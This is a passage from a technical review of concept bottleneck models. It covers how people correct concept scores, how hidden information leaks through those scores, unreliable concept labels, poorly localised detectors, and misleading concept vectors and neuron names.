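P(a) is the probability the detectors assign to those values. Suppose the detectors give a probability of 0.4 for stripes and 0.3 for a warm-coloured chest, so both count as "not detected". Switching on the stripes would change the answer to Savannah, so asking about them has a value of 0.4. Switching on the warm colour would only make Le Conte's more likely, so asking about it has a value of 0. The policy therefore asks about the stripes. If no question has a value above 0.2, it doesn't ask the user anything.

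A different policy suits models that give an answer only when they are sure enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. It values a question by

q(1 − q) × |h₁ − h₀| / cost,

where q is the detector's probability for the concept, and h₁ and h₀ are the probabilities of the answer with the concept on and off. If the other concept stays off, the stripes get 0.24 × 0.46 = 0.11 and the warm chest gets 0.21 × 0.19 = 0.04. The stripes win again, but if they took three times as long to check, the policy would ask about the warm chest. That can't change the answer, but it could make the model sure enough to give one.

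### What happens when the person is wrong

Tests of such policies often use a program to fill in the true concept values, as Chen and colleagues and Raman and colleagues did. To measure what happens with less reliable help, Skirzyński and colleagues used two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents, adapted from an earlier psychology study. The types differ in features such as head shape and whether they have antennae. Anyone can check these features, but it is hard to tell the type without a model. The pictures the model receives are only 32 pixels wide, and its detector for knees does no better than chance.

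The table shows how often a standard bottleneck model predicted the right type, depending on who made the corrections and how many they could make per robot.

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, 80% right on each concept | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% right overall | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

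An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. The bottleneck model clearly beats this when corrected with true values. When corrected by the simulated expert, it is barely ahead after one correction and falls behind after more. The most likely reason is that the first question tends to be about a concept the detector is bad at, so a person who is right 80% of the time improves on it, while later answers increasingly replace scores that were already correct.

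The language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert overall, but it was right only half the time about knees, which needed correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sources' answers on knees and changed nothing else, the results swapped too. A developer therefore can't tell from a person's average accuracy whether that person's corrections will help.

The same reasoning applies to a single correction. Suppose the detector gives a 10% probability of stripes, and a user who is right 80% of the time says they are there. If both figures are accurate and the errors are independent, the odds of stripes rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%, so setting the score to 1 would probably be a mistake. If the detector had given 40%, the user's answer would raise it to 73%, and the correction would be worth making. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025)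 is about learning when to leave a concept to an expert who makes mistakes. Any such method needs a record of how accurate people are on each concept, which a developer is more likely to have for a clinic's regular staff than for a first-time app user.

People can't correct some mistakes because the concept they need isn't on the list. In another version of the test, the list named six foot shapes, but 40% of the robots had feet of some other shape. Anyone could see whether those feet were pointed or flat, but the list had no concept for recording it. Even with every listed concept set to its true value, the model was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

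No people took part in these simulations. The researchers also tried true corrections on real photographs. On skin images in which clinicians had labelled seven concepts, up to five corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, but some of those concepts are patterns that only a trained person can judge. On 25 bird species, ten corrections raised accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.5%, and reaching 70.6% required correcting all 312 attributes. When software had labelled the concepts, even true corrections could make a model less accurate, because of leakage.

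Lay people may be most useful where each check is simple but there are many to do. In a second test, a bottleneck model classified handwritten Sudoku grids as valid or invalid by checking 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It had to be right on 99% of the grids it answered, and people could help with the rest. The model handled 80% of the grids alone, while an ordinary network was confident enough to answer only 3%. If people checked up to three concepts in each uncertain grid, the bottleneck model could handle 84%. If they checked every concept in those grids, it could handle 88%, but the extra checking took more work than it saved.

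### Changing how the model uses a concept

Besides correcting the concepts for one photograph, a person can change the label predictor, which affects every later answer. People who know the full rule connecting the concepts to the answer can write it into the predictor directly. For example, a Sudoku grid is valid only if all 27 checks pass. When Skirzyński and colleagues mislabeled 30% of the training grids, an ordinary network lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy and a learned label predictor lost about five, but the wrong labels had no effect on a predictor with the rule written in.

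More often, a person knows only that a concept shouldn't count, and removes it by setting its weight to zero. This can go wrong even when the reason seems good. Both types of robot can have knees, and the detector couldn't recognise them, so a developer could reasonably decide that knees should not count as evidence for a Drent. Removing knees raised the model's accuracy before any corrections. But knees did matter, and were the concept people could help with most. With knees removed, correcting every concept improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight when knees were included. A developer who tested the model without corrections would have concluded that the removal was an improvement.

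Developers can also change the training data. If a network associates tench with human faces, they can add photographs of tench without anglers. Balayn and colleagues suggest this kind of rebalancing but leave testing it to future work.

Lay people can often tell that a concept is irrelevant to the answer, as with the anglers' faces or the snow behind the Samoyeds. It is harder for them to notice that a model counts a concept in the wrong direction. A patient would probably not have objected when the skin model counted "scar" as a sign that a lesion was benign, because spotting that mistake takes medical knowledge.

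## Hidden information in concept scores

When a model counts a concept in the wrong direction, as the skin model did with "scar", a doctor can see the concept on the list and object to it. But a model can also use a concept score in a way that no reader of the list could notice.

Suppose a model has to distinguish two sparrow species, A and B, that both have striped chests. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The detector gives "striped chest" a score of 0.70 for photographs of A and 0.95 for photographs of B. The explanation says "striped chest, present" both times, and the reader, who can see the stripes, agrees. The label predictor then computes

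score for B = −16.5 + 20 × (striped chest).

A stripe score of 0.70 gives a logit of −2.5, or a probability of 0.08 for species B, and a score of 0.95 gives 2.5, or 0.92. Both species have stripes, so the stripes can't explain the model's answer. The model separates the species by the difference in their scores, which might come from the bill or the background. Showing the scores wouldn't help much, since most readers would take 0.70 to mean that the detector is less sure about the stripes.

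### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage is information in a concept score other than whether the named concept is present. Researchers distinguish two kinds by comparing the learned score, Ĉ, with the true concept, C.

In task leakage, the score carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

If the two sparrows are equally likely, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species, because both have stripes, while the score gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species.

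In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries extra information about another:

I(Ĉ₁; C₂) > I(C₁; C₂).

For example, a model might give "striped chest" a higher score when a bird also has a white throat. Birds with striped chests may really have white throats more often, so only correlation beyond the real one counts as leakage.

A simpler measure needs only accuracy figures. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus

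Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible with the true concepts, 0).

One experiment tested for hidden information in concept scores using small pictures of clothing and eight concepts, such as "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts don't distinguish between them, and a label predictor given the true concepts was right only 60% of the time. A standard bottleneck model with the same eight concepts was right 91.2% of the time. The extra 31 percentage points must have come from something other than the concepts.

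If a model is more accurate than the true concepts allow, its concept scores must be leaking extra information. Scores can also leak without pushing accuracy above that limit. In the usual bird data, for example, the true concepts identify every species, so the limit is 100% and no model can exceed it, however much its scores leak.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers noticed the problem soon after bottleneck models took their present form in 2020. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reused the knee x-rays to train models with only one of the ten clinical concepts. One concept gives little information about the grade of arthritis, so these models should have done badly.

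A label predictor given the true value of a single concept had a typical error (root mean square) between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 with a single concept score. With all ten concepts, their error fell only slightly, to 0.42, while the error of the predictor with true values fell to 0.16. The joint models had evidently put most of the information they could extract from the x-ray into one score. Independent and sequential training gave errors close to those of the predictor with true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only method that works as intended.

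Mahinpei and colleagues also studied leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei's team found leakage even when the scores could only be 0 or 1, although it was weaker.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the scores add for someone who already has the true concepts:

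I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

To estimate how much hidden information the scores contain, one classifier is trained to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another from the true concepts and the scores together. If the second classifier's predictions are less uncertain, the scores contain information about the answer that the true concepts don't. In tests mainly on artificial data, where the amount of leakage was controlled, the estimates mostly rose and fell with that amount. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, so small values should be interpreted with caution.

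Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give each concept its own score for task leakage:

task leakage = max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y)).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the invented stripes score 1. A similar formula covers each pair of concepts. With separate scores, a developer can find out which concepts are risky to correct.

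One example of leakage has two yes/no concepts and an answer that is "yes" if at least one is present. When the first concept is absent, the answer depends entirely on the second. A leaky model could therefore score the first concept 0.1 if the second is also absent and 0.4 if the second is present (invented numbers). Both scores mean the first concept is absent, but 0.1 leads to "no" and 0.4 leads to "yes".

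Parisini and colleagues trained three models on this task and looked at how the scores for the first concept were distributed:

- In the first model, the concept detectors and the label predictor trained independently, and the label predictor received only yes/no values. Apart from a small group of uncertain cases near 0.5, the detector's scores closely followed the true concept.
- The second model trained jointly with λ = 1, where λ is the weight on concept errors. Its scores also varied with the other concept and the answer.
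- The third model trained jointly with λ = 0.01. Its scores resembled the answer more than the concept they were named after.

The first two models were equally accurate at detecting concepts with a cut-off of 0.5, so concept accuracy, the figure papers usually report, didn't reveal the leakage.

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on hidden information. In another pair of models, which worked with computer-drawn scenes, both detected the concepts and predicted the answers with an accuracy that rounds to 100%. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with true values, one model stayed at 100%, while the other fell to about 33%. The concepts were already right, so the replacements can have changed hardly any from "present" to "absent" or the reverse. They only removed the differences between scores that the second model's label predictor depended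 on.

Across eight test settings, the correlation between task leakage and the accuracy lost after such corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older leakage measure, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Task leakage did worst on photographs of skin lesions, where it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy between models. The inter-concept measure was less consistent than task leakage and did slightly worse than the older measure in three of the eight settings.

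Both 2025 methods require true concept labels. Developers who use CLIP to score phrases from a language model usually don't have these labels, and Parisini and colleagues expect models built this way to leak too.

### Why concept labels don't prevent it

Concept scores can carry other information even when a model is trained on concept labels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that training requires each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude everything else. In the extreme case, what the model stores for "striped chest" could encode the whole photograph and still meet the requirement.

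The sparrow example shows why joint training rewards leakage. Suppose the error on a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct value. If "striped chest" scores 0.95 for both species, the concept error is 0.05, but the model can't use the score to tell the species apart, so the answer error is 0.69. Lowering the score for species A to 0.70 raises the average concept error to 0.20 and cuts the answer error to 0.08. The leak therefore lowers the total error unless λ, the weight on the concept error, is above about 4.

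A higher λ doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller gap between the scores can leak the same information. With scores of 0.94 and 0.95 and a weight of 500 instead of 20, the label predictor separates the species just as well, and λ would have to exceed about 116 before the leak stopped lowering the total loss. Real training may not find such a precise solution. But Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage only to a minimum above zero, and that very high values could make models learn the task badly or leak more again.

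They also identified three other causes:

- The score has more room than the concept needs. Scores with an unlimited range leaked more than probabilities between 0 and 1.
- The concept set lacks something that the answer depends on. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- The label predictor is too simple for the task. When the answer depended on combinations of concepts that a weighted sum can't express, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

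The last cause is a problem for explanations meant for lay users, which often rely on weighted sums. If a weighted sum can't express the real rule, training may encode the missing part in the concept scores. A more readable label predictor can therefore make the concepts less reliable. This doesn't happen with every task. In the bird task, a weighted sum of the true concepts predicts the label almost perfectly.

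Parisini and colleagues recommend that developers train several label predictors on the true concepts before building the full model, starting with a weighted sum. If only more complicated predictors work, using a weighted sum will encourage leakage. If none work, the concepts don't determine the answer.

Almudévar and colleagues measured how much hidden information concept scores carry. They tested models on identifying the shape of an object in a computer-drawn coloured room. The only concepts were the object's colour and size, which are almost no help in identifying its shape. A standard bottleneck model still named the shape correctly every time, and its explanation would have read something like "red, small, therefore a cube". Two designs that pass on only yes/no values were right 29.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four shapes.

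The models also kept information that was useless for the task. In the same scenes, for example, the scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about the room's orientation.

### Correct corrections, wrong answers

Leakage can make a correct intervention produce a wrong answer. Suppose the photograph shows species A, with a score of 0.70, and the model correctly answers "A". A user correctly confirms that the chest is striped, and the system sets the score to 1, which erases the only information that separated the two species. The label predictor now computes −16.5 + 20 = 3.5, a probability of 0.97 for B, so the model wrongly changes its answer to B.

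Some systems insert a typical high score instead of 1. Here that would be about 0.95, which also means B.

The same thing happened with the clothing pictures. As Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced more scores with true values, the standard model's accuracy fell from 91% to about 60%, the level that the concepts alone can support. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts could increase a standard model's errors on photographs. This could have serious results in a clinic. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Whether the cancer has spread also matters but isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to store signs of it in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change what the model has recorded about the cancer's spread.

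If correcting concept scores to their true values lowers a standard bottleneck model's accuracy, that is good evidence of leakage. A model can leak and still respond well to corrections, so a good response doesn't rule leakage out.

### Remedies and their price

Kalampalikis and colleagues compared several designs on the clothing and bird pictures. The table shows how often each gave the right answer.

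| Model | Clothing, 8 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Label predictor given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100% |
| Standard bottleneck model | 91.2% | 73.8% |
| Two designs with yes/no scores | 52.3% and 57.7% | 67.0% and 70.6% |
| Structured paths | 57.1% | 71.1% |
| Structured paths and a side channel | 92.4% | 72.9% |
| Network without concepts | 92.7% | 74.9% |

**Yes/no scores.** The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it. In the sparrow example, 0.70 and 0.95 both become 1, so the model can no longer separate the species. Rounding lowers accuracy a lot when the concepts are insufficient, as with the clothing, and less with the birds. It also rules out partial answers, such as entering 0.7 for a user who is 70% sure.

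Researchers disagree about whether rounding stops leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues say that it does by definition, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues reportedly still found some. The disagreement is probably due to how the label predictor is trained. Suppose two bird species both have stripes, but a detector misses them on 40% of birds of species A and only 5% of species B. Its yes/no outputs then give 0.14 bits of information about the species, although the true concept gives none. A label predictor trained on those outputs could learn that "no stripes" suggests A. A predictor trained on the true concept labels could not, and Parisini and colleagues' definition covers only models trained that way.

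**Extra scores without names.** Another approach gives the model extra, unnamed scores for information the concepts miss. Kalampalikis and colleagues call this a side channel, and others call its contents unsupervised concepts. It restored the accuracy on clothing to 92.4%, and correcting the concepts does not change the side channel. But a model may learn to use the side channel and ignore the concepts, in which case corrections have no effect. To prevent this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the channel off at random during training and require the concepts to supply more than half of the model's predictive power, though nearly half can still come from the unnamed scores.

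Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to training, an information penalty, which penalises scores that differ from a fixed target. For a yes/no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so photographs of both sparrows should end up near 3. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes tiny differences hard to use.

On the computer-drawn scenes, a strong penalty removed all the measured extra information, and accuracy at naming the shape fell from 100% to 30.1%. A weak penalty removed most of that information, yet the model still named every shape, so the scores must still have contained information about the shape. The method was less effective on photographs. On the bird photographs, the strongest penalty reduced the measured extra information from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On a collection of everyday objects and animals,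 the extra information fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

**Structured paths.** Kalampalikis and colleagues also let the designer specify which concepts may affect which answers. "T-shirt" can depend on "tops" but not on "shoes", so the model can't use the score for shoes to separate T-shirts from shirts. Without these restrictions, a version of their model had an accuracy surplus of 30 percentage points. Treating some concepts as mutually exclusive, so that a garment can't count as both shoes and a top, reduced the surplus to 8 points. Restricting the paths from concepts to answers reduced it to zero.

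That zero does not rule out a small leak. "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" all depend on "tops", and the score for tops could still differ between them, for example 0.70 for one and 0.95 for another. The restricted models were right about 57% of the time, and the true concepts allow 60%, so a small leak could raise accuracy without pushing it above 60%. The restriction also requires someone to know which concepts belong with which answers. Shorter paths do directly help readers, who have fewer concepts to check for each answer.

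### The case for allowing leakage

All of these remedies treat leakage as a fault. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful but denies that it always is. He argues that real concept sets usually lack something that the answer depends on, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate, and surveys suggest that people care more about accuracy than about explanations. An accurate model therefore has to get the missing information from the input, and the question is whether it can do so without making the concepts useless.

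Under one definition, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The conditions assume that what the model stores for each concept has two parts, a concept part that a correction changes and a remainder R that it does not change.

1. Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the input. The remainder contains everything in the input that helps to predict the answer and that the concepts miss.
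2. Localisation: the concept part adds about as much information about the answer as the true concept would, given everything else the model stores.

The leak in the sparrow example isn't benign, because the concept and the extra information are stored in the same number. A benign version would store 1 for the stripes of both species and use a second number to separate A from B, so confirming the stripes would do no damage.

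To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error in the answer when all the concepts have their true values. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency if corrections already affect only the concept part. He has no general way to enforce localisation, but hypothesises that it tends to follow because neural networks favour simple solutions.

His main test uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model with no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unnamed scores and the new training term identified 73.3%. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts made the second model even more accurate. Without the new term, correcting concepts had little effect on a model with so many unnamed scores.

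Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five scores each of the two models weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the models had 4.3 of the five in common, almost as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. He asks why anyone who considers the non-leaky model interpretable should deny that the leaky one is.

### Taking a score at face value

A lay reader relies on concept scores to show whether each concept is present and, together, to account for the answer. Benign leakage is compatible with the first use, because the concept part is accurate and a correction changes only that part. This is an improvement on the 0.70 and 0.95.

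The second use is harder to reconcile with it. The unnamed scores raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they must determine the answer for many birds. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how many, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. A reader could check all the listed concepts, find them correct and still not know why the model chose the species. If the unnamed scores depended on the background, the list would not show it.

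Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete concept set has this problem, even one that doesn't leak. That seems wrong for a model that adds up yes/no scores. Such a model may often name the wrong bird, but its concepts and weights fully explain its answer, so a reader can follow the mistake. He is more convincing when he says that a partial explanation is still useful, and few people would want a bird app that is wrong more than half the time.

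His evidence from corrections is also weaker for some designs. Concept embedding models store two groups of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Developers train these models with random corrections, and Parisini and colleagues found that the models can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever group matches the truth. Part of the improvement from an accurate correction then comes from this extra information rather than from the concept's meaning. The effect appeared in two of five collections, including the birds. It doesn't apply to the model with 500 unnamed scores, where a correction changes only the concept.

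Whether the model keeps the extra information separate and whether the explanation mentions it therefore matter for lay readers. A concept embedding model shows the reader a probability for each concept, but its label predictor uses the groups of numbers behind those probabilities, so there is no simple way to show what other information affected the prediction. A model that keeps unnamed scores separate and predicts with a weighted sum can show their total on its own line, much as multi-dimensional concept discovery reports a remainder. A reader who saw "Striped chest, +2; other visual information, +5" would at least know that checking the stripes isn't enough.

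## Concept names that do not match what the model detects

Listing unnamed information on its own line helps only if the named lines are accurate. The score next to "striped chest" comes from a detector, which may respond to something other than stripes. It may have learned from wrong labels or picked up a pattern that usually appears alongside stripes. When an analyst explains a network after training, the direction called "stripes" may also stand for other things. The reader may also understand the word differently from the person who labelled the pictures. Each fault needs its own test, because a detector can pass one test and fail another.

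### Labels that don't describe the picture

The usual CUB labels describe the species rather than what is visible in the photograph, so a detector is trained to report a striped chest even on a sparrow seen from behind. If the test photographs are labeled the same way, that report counts as correct in the published accuracy. A developer can check for this problem by asking people to relabel a sample from the photographs alone, with "can't tell" as an option, and counting how often they disagree with the original labels.

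Developers who can't pay for human labels often get them from a vision-language model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from three such models with the human or built-in labels of three image collections. The models are CLIP, Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever matches a phrase, and LLaVA-Phi3, which answers a question about whether the concept is present. The first figure in the table is precision, the share of a model's labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of the right labels that it found. Both are averaged over the concepts.

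| Source of labels | Computer-drawn scenes, 42 concepts | Celebrity faces, 39 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The models did worst on the drawn scenes, where the concepts were mostly colours and shapes, which are among the easiest for lay readers to understand. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included few such artificial pictures. So a developer can't assume that a model will label a concept reliably just because people find it simple.

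Grounding DINO's scores for the birds look excellent, but if the reference labels are the usual species-wide ones, the scores measure agreement with the species description, so a model that correctly left out a hidden tail would score lower.

Poor labels are easy to miss because the model's answers can still be correct. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly predicts a necktie but still correctly identifies the person as a man. They found that accurate answers did not guarantee accurate concepts.

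### Repairing labels with a few hundred examples

A small number of human labels can correct many of these mistakes. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine them with a pretrained image model:

1. The image model converts every picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures.
2. People label the concepts in 40 pictures, then in 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. After the first 40, the program asks only about the concepts it is least sure of.
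3. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process scores new pictures according to the labelled pictures near them, and estimates how uncertain each score is.
4. A weighted sum of the concept scores predicts the answer.

"Near" has an exact meaning here. Two pictures whose embeddings are a distance d apart have a similarity of

K = α² × exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where the program fits α and ρ to the data. At a distance of ρ the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%, so a label affects only pictures that are fairly close to the labelled one.

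The table shows several models' F1 scores for detecting the concepts. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Drawn scenes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model, every training picture labelled | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Label-free model, labels from CLIP | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Standard bottleneck model, 340 labelled pictures | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
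| Combined method with CLIP, 340 labelled pictures | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The 340 pictures made up between 0.7% and 7% of each training set. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, the label-free model's answers scored 0.99 and the fully labelled model's scored 0.96. A developer who compared only the answers would have chosen the label-free model, whose concepts were much worse.

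The combined method also gave better-calibrated scores, meaning that concepts scored at 70% were present about 70% of the time. This matters to readers who see the scores.

In these tests, however, the "expert" labels came from the same datasets that were used to score the results. If a label described the chest typical of a species but the chest was hidden in the picture, the method could spread that label as efficiently as a correct one. The skin test used seven types of lesion as its concepts, so even a model with a perfect score would only give a patient a list of diagnoses. The results are good evidence that the method needs few labels, provided that the labellers describe what is in the picture.

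### Detectors that use other parts of the picture

Even with correct labels, a detector can learn to recognise a concept from something that usually accompanies it. If birds with grey tails nearly always have grey backs, a detector can usually get "grey tail" right by checking the back. A reader would notice the problem only on a bird whose tail and back differ in colour, which is when a separate report on the tail would be most useful.

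*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether detectors use the right part of the picture. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to judge the concept. Changes outside that region shouldn't affect the detector's score.

The simplest test blacks out the concept's own region of the picture, then the region of an unrelated concept, and measures how much the score changes each time on a scale from 0 to 1.

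| Pictures | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn triangles and squares | Standard bottleneck model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard bottleneck model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | Standard bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the birds, covering the relevant part had almost the same effect as covering an irrelevant one. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had hidden, and they conclude that it used the head or body instead. The small size of all the bird figures is less informative, because most attributes are absent from any given bird, so many scores start close to zero and can't fall much.

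The species-wide labels probably contribute to this. They train the model to report a tail's colour whether or not the tail is visible, which it can do well by recognising the species from other body parts. Cleaner labels might therefore reduce both faults, but this experiment didn't test that.

A harsher test used pictures of drawn shapes, with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shape at one position did not predict the shapes at the others. The detectors identified every shape correctly. The researchers then kept the shape at one position fixed and searched for the changes at other positions that would shift its score the most. These changes shifted the score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 with the deepest networks. A network's depth seemed to matter more than its number of adjustable values.

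The same seven-layer model does well in the masking test and very badly in this one. The masking result is a better guide to ordinary use, where nobody will encounter pictures optimised to fool the detector. The harsher test shows that a detector with perfect accuracy on ordinary pictures can still be affected by the rest of the image, even when nothing there helped predict the concept in the training data.

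A theorem in the paper shows how accurate a detector can be without using its own concept at all. Suppose that s clues from other concepts each occur in at least a share β of the pictures, and that each predicts the concept with an error of at most α. Then some detector based only on those clues has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

With five clues that each occur in half the pictures and are wrong 5% of the time, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. The 0.03 is the share of pictures with none of the clues, assuming the clues occur independently. If they tend to appear together, more pictures would have none, and the error could be higher. Still, a detector for "grey tail" could plausibly be right nine times in ten without using any information from the tail.

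More varied training pictures can help. Raman and colleagues compared ordinary pictures that agreed on one concept but differed on others, and recorded the largest gap in that concept's score. The gap shrank as they trained on more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the drawn shapes and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes. Photographers can arrange bowls and spoons in any combination, but some combinations of bird features don't exist, such as a grey tail on a species that never has one.

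### Directions that mix concepts or change between layers

In the TCAV method of Kim and colleagues, a concept vector is named after the example pictures used to find it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways the name can mislead, besides the known dependence on the probe dataset.

An analyst has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. In a network trained on drawn shapes, crosses appeared to make the answer "solid red squares" more likely in one layer and less likely in the next. The classifiers for shapes were at least 93% accurate in every layer, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

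To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues take the share p of layers that show a positive influence and compute

consistency = |2 × (p − 0.5)|.

The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for the drawn shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the results for shapes and 14% for photographs were 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in those cases.

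The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect differences. Two concept vectors in different layers are equivalent only if adding the first to the earlier activations always has the same effect as adding the second to the later ones. If f is the part of the network between the layers, this requires

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂, for every activation a.

Apart from a linear part, f would have to repeat exactly with each step along v₁. A real network is unlikely to do that for a concept an analyst chose afterwards.

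**A concept vector can represent several concepts.** Nicolson and colleagues made a set of drawings in which every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could also have other colours. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, then tested it for stripes, triangles and red, and all three appeared to matter. Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so it can't have required them to be red. The vector for red also partly represented "triangle", so TCAV attributed the triangle's influence to red. Measuring the angles between concept vectors can reveal such overlaps, and here it also showed that the vector for red partly represented "not blue" and "not green".

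**Position can become part of the meaning.** If the example pictures show stripes only on the left, the vector may stand for "stripes on the left". The researchers detect this by mapping how much of the vector comes from each part of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures can reduce the bias.

### A medical explanation that looked right

All three problems matter in practice. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested it with 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks. They added three plain concepts unrelated to the disease: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders.

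The vectors for the clinical concepts were poor, even though the results looked reassuring at first. The irregular structures that worry doctors raised the score for melanoma, and many of the results agreed across layers. But with random pictures as the contrast, the classifiers behind the vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. Using pictures in which a doctor had marked the concept as absent raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" then resembled the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", more than any other. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support an explanation.

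A doctor who saw only the final chart would probably have accepted it, because it matched what she already believed. The classifiers for the plain concepts were much more accurate, at 80% to 90%, but their results were also unclear. In one layer, a ruler seemed to make the model more likely to predict melanoma, and in another, less likely.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

With language models, researchers often start with a neuron, collect the sentences that activate it most strongly, and name the neuron after what those sentences have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can go badly wrong in BERT, an early language model.

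One neuron responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs when it was tested on questions from the website Quora. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described events on particular dates, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear name.

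The researchers then checked 25 neurons, 33 random directions in the model's activations and 29 random sets of sentences. Two people looked at ten sentences at a time, without knowing whether the sentences were random, and noted any pattern. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

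The result for random directions is the most worrying. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another, even if the model doesn't use that direction for anything. This also limits what intruder tests can prove, since people could pick out the sentence that doesn't belong with ten questions about songs and still be wrong about what the neuron detects.

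The paper recommends testing a name on several collections of text. This advice is still relevant to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are usually named in the same way. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that this way of naming features is not very reliable. A study of BERT's neurons can't show how often the features' names are wrong.

### Words that people judge differently

Some mismatches would remain even if the detector reproduced its labels perfectly. For example, the labels for the celebrity photographs include "attractive", which records the taste of whoever did the labelling. The detector would only have learned to imitate that taste, but a reader who is told that it detected "attractive" might take this for a property of the face, like "wearing glasses".

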